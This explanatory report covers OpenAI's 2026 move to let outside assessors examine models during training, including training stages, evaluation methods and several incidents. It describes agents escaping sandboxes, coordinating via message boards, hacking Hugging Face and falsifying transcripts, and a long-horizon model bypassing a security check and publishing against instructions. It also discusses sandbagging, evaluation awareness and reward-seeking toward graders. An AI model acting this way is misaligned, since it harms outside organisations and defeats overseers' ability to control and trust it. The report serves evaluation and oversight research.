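# OpenAI's September 2026 plan to let outside assessors examine its models during training

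## What OpenAI announced, and how outside testing worked before

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, has let outside organisations test its most capable models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, usually shortly before a public release. On 22 September 2026 it announced that this work would start earlier. Outside assessors (organisations or individuals who examine a company's models or safety work) would run technical safety assessments while OpenAI was training and evaluating a model and while its own staff were using it, as well as before launch.

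OpenAI announced the plan in a blog post, which Bloomberg had reported on in advance. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company was in talks with groups including METR and Redwood Research. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts, said it was talking to organisations it had used before and to new ones.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do on their own and whether those abilities could become dangerous. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. The schedule for this access did not depend on public releases.

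Redwood Research, another Berkeley nonprofit, works mainly on what its researchers call AI control, which means stopping an AI system from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. Its researchers design monitoring and restrictions for models, then test those safeguards by trying to get around them, often using a model as the attacker.

METR and Redwood had already carried out a sensitive investigation for OpenAI. The company commissioned it after its own models broke out of containment earlier in 2026 and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

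杨 reported Ahmad's reasons for the change in *OpenAI新举措*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Ahmad said OpenAI had usually brought in outside groups only before a release, to assess safety and test capabilities. As the risks rose, she said, the company wanted to give training and evaluation the same weight as deployment. She also said OpenAI might invite assessors into its offices for the most sensitive work, as it had before. Working on site presumably lets a company show assessors material it would not send out.

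OpenAI was under some pressure to act. Employees of several leading AI companies had recently spoken in public about the danger of catastrophic harm, partly because models from OpenAI and other developers had repeatedly intruded on other organisations' systems during tests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed with him. Anthropic had also announced, a week before OpenAI, that it would bring in staff from the consulting firm Accenture as outside assessors.

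In its announcement, OpenAI did not name any organisation that had signed an agreement, give a date for a first assessment or set terms of access. Altman had been more definite on 12 September, when he promised independent assessors employee-level access and the right to publish. Ten days later, OpenAI said only that assessors might work in its offices in the most sensitive cases.

OpenAI listed its priorities for these assessments: strong independence, scientific rigour, sound security and a clear division of responsibilities. On the same day it published a longer document by Ahmad, which set out four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises that document. The list and the document described how OpenAI thought assessment should work, but did not commit the company to a particular assessor.

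### The stages of training

"During training" covers months of different kinds of work, so the value of the promise depends on which kinds an assessor gets to see.

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, starts out as billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, with random values. In pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and has it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the fragments that really came next more probable. By the end, the model has picked up grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning. But it still only continues text, so if a user types in a question, it may answer, or it may produce five more questions in the same style.

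Engineers then train the model on examples of good answers, and after that with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a software bug. A scorer, which may be an automatic test, a second model or a system that imitates human ratings, grades the attempt. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the choices that led to high scores more likely. The full record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning and actions, is called a rollout. A large run produces far more rollouts than people can read.

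A scorer can only reward what it measures. If a model makes a test pass by altering the test instead of repairing the software, it still gets a high score, and RL strengthens that behavior just as it would have strengthened a real repair. Earning a high score through a shortcut that the task's designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

Besides writing answers, models in RL run commands, use tools and work through long tasks, so the company has to confine an unfinished model in an isolated environment, or sandbox, while it learns. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at different points in training and run their own evaluations on them.

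Internal deployment, when a company's own staff and systems start to use a model, often begins well before public release. They may use it to write code or run experiments, for instance, while other engineers continue to train it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, assigns different protections to each stage: sandboxes during research, then tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and close monitoring during internal deployment, then protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once customers have the model. At release, the company adds safeguards such as filters and monitors. It usually also publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them.

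Outside tests used to come near the end of this sequence. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), assessors until recently often worked on the final checkpoint, shortly before the model's public release. Apollo, which tests models for deception, had a stake in the matter because it was preparing to become an embedded assessor, which works inside a company for a period with access to some internal systems and staff. But Ahmad's description of the old practice agrees with Apollo's.

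Some outside assessors had seen unfinished OpenAI models before the September plan. In a survey response published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. In July 2026, Apollo's tests compared GPT-5.6 with pre-release checkpoints, according to a summary in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. In these cases, assessors tested the behavior of checkpoints from models that were headed for launch. The September plan would let outsiders examine the training run that produces a checkpoint and how staff are using it.

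### Outside testing before September 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, its fullest account of its earlier arrangements for outside testing. It divides the work into independent evaluations, methodology reviews, and probing by subject experts.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team applied its own methods to a question about a model's capabilities and reached its own conclusion. OpenAI arranged a broad set of these for GPT-5, which tested whether the model could work alone on long tasks, whether it would deceive people or undermine their oversight of it, whether it could plan laboratory work in biology, and how well it could attack computer systems. The measures included METR's time horizon, illustrated below by the test of GPT-5.4, and SecureBio's test of virology skills.

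For this work OpenAI supplied early checkpoints, some of its own test results and, where a team needed it, a guarantee not to retain the team's data. Teams working on cyberattacks and biological risks tried the models both with and without safety mitigations. Testing without mitigations matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it, and somebody may later find a way round the refusal. Several teams could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI said this was to let them spot sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test, and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. The final answer may not show either behaviour.

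In a method review, outside assessors checked OpenAI's experiment instead of running their own. They did this for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose parameters anyone can download. Once such a model is released, its maker cannot withdraw it or control who retrains it. OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in fields such as biology and cyberattack, to test whether a malicious person could bring it to the "High" level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

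Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the computing power or staff to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI had assessors examine its version over several weeks. They received rollouts from the evaluations and details of the retraining, and sent back recommendations. OpenAI changed the procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. This was the closest the older practice came to letting outsiders inspect training, although they were inspecting a stress test rather than the training of the model OpenAI meant to publish.

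Probing by subject experts was less formal. For GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by itself, OpenAI invited biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request, however harmful. The experts then scored how much the model's guidance would help someone with their level of training and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated beginner materially closer to doing something dangerous competently. Fixed sets of questions measure this poorly because so much depends on whether the advice would work in a real laboratory. The method's weakness is that it relies on experts' opinions of what a novice could do, without testing any novices.

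All three kinds of work could influence a release, and the gpt-oss review clearly changed something, but OpenAI limited what assessors could see. The company wrote that by default it gave them access to models that were intended for the public or ready for production, and that it gave deeper access when an evaluation required it. Assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. Its list of what it supplied for independent evaluations includes models, reasoning and selected test results, but not training data, records of RL runs or logs of how employees used a model. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) that it expected its staff to see internal information at OpenAI that outside assessors had not generally been able to get.

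### What a test could establish: GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), dated 29 May, explains why the older kind of test had run into difficulties. Early evaluations treated a model as a chatbot, with a tester asking a question and grading the reply. Newer models act over many steps with tools, and their performance depends heavily on the harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory and lets the model retry after a mistake. A poor harness can hide an ability that the model has.

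The same holds for tests of safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to build a harness for attacking GPT-5.5. The institute found a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden material across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided. Testers who relied on simple prompts might have overestimated the safeguards.

METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows the opposite error, a score that is too high. METR's measure, the time horizon, expresses ability as a length of task. METR takes a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and establishes how long each one takes a skilled person. It has the model attempt them all and fits a curve to the results:

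P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the task length at which METR would expect the model to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model runs.

The first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Models complete few of the longest tasks, and those few successes strongly affect where the curve crosses one half. Reclassifying a handful of them can change the estimate a lot, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that most of the successes were false.

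The lower figure is the better guide to what GPT-5.4 could do without cheating, but it may be too low. Reviewers who count a hacked attempt as a failure may mark the model down on a task it could have completed properly if it hadn't found the shortcut first. OpenAI advised assessors to report such adjustments and explain the reasons for them, so that readers can see how much a result depends on them.

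The correction was possible only because someone looked at the attempts themselves. OpenAI wrote that METR and Apollo had been able to use reasoning traces and similar material in their evaluations since GPT-5. Even so, this kind of test detects a model's shortcuts without identifying which part of its training rewarded them.

Apollo led GPT-5.5 to understand that a high score on a test might cause its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release, then watched for deliberate failure. GPT-5.5 answered almost everything correctly, but Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52 per cent of the samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. The result therefore leaves open whether GPT-5.5 would have behaved as well if it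 had believed the stakes were real, and repeating the same kind of test on the same finished model is unlikely to settle that.

### Timeline, September to November 2026

- 12 September: Altman promises independent assessors employee-level access and the right to publish their findings.
- 22 September: OpenAI announces assessment during training, evaluation and internal deployment, and publishes Ahmad's document on what assessors should test. It names METR and Redwood Research as two of the groups it is talking to.
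- 28 September: OpenAI publishes early guidelines, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration.
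- 16 November: OpenAI names its first embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Redwood Research is not among them. Researchers told NPR, for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise.

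## Harm that can occur before a model is released

OpenAI's September plan makes sense only if something can go wrong before the point at which assessors used to arrive. METR had argued as much in January 2025, and Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that outside testing needs assessors inside the company to be meaningful. Their case comes down to four premises:

1. A model can have dangerous abilities well before its release.
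2. During training, testing and internal deployment, the model acts on real computer systems.
3. A test just before release therefore comes after some of the risk.
4. Outsiders who were present earlier would notice what the company misses, or make it known.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* makes the case for the first three. Car makers run crash tests before they sell a car because the main danger is to the customer. AI companies and outside assessors, including METR, had likewise focused on testing before release. But a powerful model can endanger people who never use it. A thief who copies its parameters gets its abilities whether or not the company ever releases it. Employees can misuse it in secret. The model may also pursue an aim that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company, and METR thought this could happen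 even during training. Testing shortly before release does little to prevent theft and comes too late to prevent harm during internal use.

METR added that a company can end the risk from customers or staff using a model by withdrawing it, but that stopping a training run leaves the parameters on the company's computers, where somebody can still steal them.

METR still wanted tests before release, which help prevent misuse by customers. It also wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, and to improve their monitoring, security and what they told the public. Independent experts would scrutinise these measures, but the companies would do most of the work. Someone could therefore accept the first three premises and reject the fourth.

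In 2025 METR was writing mostly about what could happen. By late September 2026 OpenAI had disclosed three cases that test the argument.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox without direct internet access. It ran copies of the models as agents, which use tools to work through a task without step-by-step instructions. Some of these agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

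The trouble had begun about two months earlier, in training. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | In training runs, agents stuck on tasks they could not complete probed the network limits. They began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. | Around 26 May an internal team saw message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access. |
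| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the shared service. | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the service. | Responders found the intrusion on 5 July, took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter limits. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. |
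| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. | OpenAI did not detect the breach. |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–21 July | Agents took over more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. Staff connected OpenAI's agents with the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and the company disclosed this on 21 July. |
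| 25 July | – | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. |

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behaviour on site. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

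The first two premises hold here because the models could find previously unknown weaknesses in software and used them against another company. The third premise is too weak. OpenAI had never intended to release the research model that caused most of the damage, so a test timed to its release would never have taken place.

OpenAI called the breach an outlier and attributed it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. There is evidence for this. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

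I expect broken tasks and missing safeguards to be common before release, though, so neither finding weakens the second premise much. The hundredfold difference even supports the third premise, because an assessor who tested only the finished product, with its protections on, could have been reassured.

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, agents probed infrastructure outside their task more and more often, and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Rebuilding the service had removed the old message board without changing the model, which OpenAI had trained while that board existed. Agents from this model set up a new board on 8 July, and OpenAI thinks training probably made the idea more obvious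 to them.

### The long-horizon model

OpenAI described the second case on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had trained a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods and given a limited number of staff monitored access. The staff saw failures that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to OpenAI's Slack, but the competition's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the competition's instructions. Earlier models had given up when they reached the sandbox's restrictions, but this one spent about an hour finding a way around them and then published its work.

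OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leak seems to have done no damage and may have helped the competition, but it shows that a company can do little once a model has acted in public.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model bypassed the check and wrote that it was doing so, both to the user and in its reasoning.

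OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to retain instructions better over long rollouts, and added a monitor that tracks a whole session and can halt it. Then it restored limited access. OpenAI gave no dates for the pause, but by 20 July access had been restored for several weeks, so the failures probably happened in June or earlier.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model may not misbehave in the same way when a situation is repeated.

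This case supports the first three premises and counts somewhat against the fourth. OpenAI's own staff found the problem, stopped it and published an account. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so companies should start with limited, monitored use. This supports examining models earlier, but the company can do that itself.

OpenAI also wrote in the 20 July post that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. On the same day, its responders connected other agents with the attack on Hugging Face. The two are compatible because OpenAI did not monitor everything in the same way. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal and policy advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the company's admission that its reasoning monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

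### The incident of 20 September and the pause

OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and announced new rules on 18 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff had to pause the run if they could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

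About a month later, on 20 September, an agent in a training run was working on an information-search task that OpenAI had meant it to do using a stored, offline copy of the web. Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that the agent instead sent queries to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, five times as long as the August rules gave staff to rule out a false alarm.

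OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September, three days after announcing its plan for outside assessors. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the two assumptions behind OpenAI's safety case for the run, which were that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and although monitoring did detect the problem, detection did not stop it.

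The company halted the affected run. On 25 September it announced that it was also pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

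*Managing frontier AI risk* later dated the pause from 20 September, the day of the incident, although OpenAI decided to stop the other work only afterwards. The pause ended on 1 October. Since then, OpenAI's frontier training has run without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

A few queries to a chatbot are a small harm compared with the July breach. They matter mainly because they came after fixes meant to prevent this kind of escape, which makes it harder to treat July as an isolated event. Kahn also reported that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents since July. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. I think the first three premises are well established, at least for OpenAI.

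### Would an assessor have caught it?

It isn't clear that an outside assessor would have done better with the same evidence. An OpenAI team saw the message board in May. Responders investigated the agents' activity in June and found a serious intrusion in July. These people knew the systems and had far more access than an assessor is likely to get, but the tests still continued.

When Apollo Research argued earlier for outside reviews of training runs, it conceded that developers have much more context and expertise for investigating their own runs than outsiders could build up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also supports outside assessments, holds that they cannot replace a company's internal safety work.

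Apollo answers that recognising scheming takes skills that developers don't necessarily need to build models. Assessors could develop those skills by studying several companies' models, though Apollo thinks this works only if outside reviews become normal practice.

The Hugging Face case gives that answer some support. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' communication in early July, and that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Someone whose job was to look for coordination between agents could plausibly have taken the message board more seriously, though this is a guess.

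There is better evidence that outsiders can interpret an incident differently once they have the records. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Trying to deceive whatever checks the work is more worrying than ordinary cheating, such as copying an answer, because people rely on such checks to oversee models.

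The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may be compatible, since an agent can leave the underlying log intact but still create a record that misleads an assessor who relies on transcripts.

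But Wijk and colleagues arrived after the breach, when everyone knew which week and which test to examine. The fourth premise depends on outsiders noticing something beforehand, and none of the three cases tests that.

The other half of the premise, that outsiders would make problems known, has stronger support. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts they had found on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. They had reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

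In September, Transluce, later one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, reported two more episodes. It found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, according to Kahn. It also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this second attempt when Condon wrote about it.

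The wiki researchers did not need inside access to OpenAI, because the agents had left public traces. An assessor inside the company could add most where there are no public traces, as with the warnings in May and June, provided the assessor was free to speak about them.

### What an assessor would have needed to see, and when

An assessor would have needed the rollouts from training runs in May to find the first signs of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's later review covered millions of rollouts, far more than anyone could read. METR has asked that investigators be able to run automated classifiers over training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* also describes METR's case for ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to determine how it affected the model's behaviour.

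These tools work best when the investigator knows what to look for. OpenAI wrote that hindsight had improved its searches. In May, an assessor would have had to think of searching for agents that left notes for each other.

OpenAI's incident records would have been easier for an assessor to use. An assessor who learned what the internal team saw around 26 May would have had more than six weeks before the breach began on 11 July. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the intrusion found on 5 July came to light six days before it. Together, these entries gave good reason to ask why the tests were restarting on 7 July.

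A list of the activities that the reasoning monitors covered would have been even more useful. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. I discount that claim somewhat, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what had gone wrong, and because people can dismiss an alert, as they did in June. But an assessor could have learned just by asking that the monitors did not cover these tests.

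Assessors who visited only occasionally might easily have missed all this. Only four days passed between the restart of testing and the start of the breach. Even after the breach, Wijk and colleagues needed three visits totalling six days, partly because the data they first received was incomplete. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. The earlier training incidents were outside their remit.

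Scheduling tests by a model's ability has a different weakness because it could miss early warnings. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has suggested testing at intervals, for example when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks. But the first warnings in May came from agents working on things like a spreadsheet, and a benchmark score would not necessarily have led anyone to check them. Continuous access to incident records seems better suited to catching such warnings.

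To examine the long-horizon model, an assessor would have needed records of staff sessions from the first day of internal use. OpenAI had these records and acted on them. With access to them, an outside assessor could have checked OpenAI's account, including how long the model kept running after the first failure and what the monitoring had missed.

In the September incident, an assessor would have been most useful before the run began. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, so a person watching the run would have added little. Before the run, an assessor with the safety case could have tested whether the model really had no way to reach the internet and whether the automatic shutdown worked. Such tests also carry some risk. A Meta model broke into another organisation's system after an outside testing company made a configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its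 new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website.

An assessor who objected to restarting the tests in July would also have needed to reach somebody with the power to stop them. The OpenAI team that saw the message board in May had not managed to make its importance clear to the people in charge of incident response.

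## What training records show that tests of a finished model miss

Incidents are one reason to assess models during training. The other is that training affects how a model behaves when it recognises a test, so a finished model can pass a safety test because it recognises the test rather than because it is safe.

If the grader (the automatic scorer in RL) rewards honest answers, a model that is trying to be honest will give the same answers as a model that is trying to get a high score. The two will behave differently only when the grader rewards something else, or when they think nobody is checking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. This differs from reward hacking, because a reward-seeking model that expects the grader to penalize cheating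 won't cheat, and it will do well in a test for cheating.

### Good results with two explanations

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, out of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or failing a test on purpose. They taught the models written principles against such actions and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that, across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

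According to the summary in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, these were controlled stress tests in unusual settings, and the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicates the results. The released version of o3 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test of alignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports that this recognition affected how often the model misbehaved.

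A simple sum gives an idea of how much awareness could explain. If a model recognises a share *a* of the tests, then

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

The training probably did reduce o3's covert behaviour. If it had only made o3 better at recognising tests, and had not changed its behaviour in the tests it failed to recognise, o3 would have had to recognise at least 97 per cent of them and behave perfectly in all of those for the measured rate to fall from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent. That seems unlikely. But 0.4 per cent could still be far too low as a forecast of how often the model acts covertly when it doesn't suspect a test. If the trained model recognised 80 per cent of the tests, behaved perfectly in those and acted covertly in 2 per cent of the rest, the measured rate would also be 0.4 per cent, a fifth of its rate when it suspected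 nothing.

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 described earlier, which gave the model a reason to fail on purpose, has the same problem. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in both versions of one test and 99.6 per cent correctly in another. Eight months earlier, GPT-5 had sometimes underperformed deliberately to avoid losing abilities, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that OpenAI had fixed this behaviour.

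This is less certain because the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 52 per cent of the samples. It showed none in the comparison samples, so the threatened consequence probably caused the suspicion. This problem is hard to avoid, because a test for strategic failure has to give the model some reason to fail.

However, GPT-5.5 got almost everything right, so it must have done so even in the 48 per cent of samples without clear signs of suspicion. That is mild evidence that it wasn't just behaving well for the test, unless it had suspicions it didn't write down.

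Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment of another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a further one two days later, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. It said it could not properly evaluate the model's alignment, partly because the model recognised tests so readily. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

More realistic tests might help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes trying to build them from recorded sessions in which OpenAI staff used coding agents. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue these sessions from the middle, with a simulator in place of the real tools. Another model, shown one real and one simulated session, picked the real one 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. In these tests, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor.

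This seems a better guide to ordinary work than an invented scenario, but it can only reproduce situations like those staff have already been in. Even for a nearly finished model, it also requires records of internal use, which outside assessors have generally not had.

### How awareness of tests grew during training

To find out where o3's awareness came from, OpenAI ran the same tests on checkpoints from a stretch of RL that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. An automated monitor checked the model's reasoning for what the researchers call metagaming, which is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. On an impossible programming task, for instance, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

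On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, even though this stretch of training included no such tests. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming. In a test called Log Falsification, where the model is under pressure to falsify records of values that exceed a limit, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

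In a sandbagging test, awareness grew when a high score would block the model's deployment, but not when the researchers changed the instructions so that a low score would block it. Apollo later found a similar contrast in GPT-5.5. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 acquired its awareness in the same way, but OpenAI wrote that metagaming had also increased in more recent training runs.

The model rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in early checkpoints, but later it increasingly used them for whatever might be overseeing or scoring it. The researchers noticed this only through extensive manual reading. An assessor who first saw "aggregator" in the finished model's reasoning could easily mistake it for a technical term.

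The monitor could only count what the model wrote down. Successful reward hacking in the training tasks stayed very low throughout, even as metagaming increased. The model's behaviour didn't improve either, and in many of the alignment tests the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose.

### Whether the model acts on its beliefs about the grader

A model can think about its grader without acting on those thoughts. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and measured what happened to its behaviour:

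1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and another authority preferred the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership single ones.
2. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
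4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code.

The researchers could have put the preferences in the instructions, but a capable model may then conclude that it is being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 did conclude this, and wrote the code in the style that users wanted. The researchers set the grader's preferences against those of a second authority because a model that learns only the grader's preferences may assume that users share them, and follow them for the users' sake.

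If R₁ is the share of answers with double quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and R₂ is the share when the other authority does, the measure is

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The gap uses logarithms because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move, which would hide a strong preference.

The researchers did this for four checkpoints from o3's capability training, with 36 retrained copies of each, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The gap moved towards the grader from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the grader conflicted with OpenAI's leadership, users or an invented European law. The gap changed comparatively little when two of those other authorities conflicted with each other. The trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on longer coding exercises and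 on tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
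|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the logarithmic scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The fake documents mainly affected the late checkpoint when they led it to believe that the grader rewards honesty, which lowered its rate of breaking promises to 9 per cent. In the other condition, it broke promises nearly as often before reading the documents as after, so they did not teach it to do so.

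When a test made it obvious that honesty was being graded, the late checkpoint broke its promise in 9 per cent of cases and the early one in 24 per cent, so an assessor using such a test would have preferred the late checkpoint. But the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. The difference between the two conditions also widened in the Log Falsification test.

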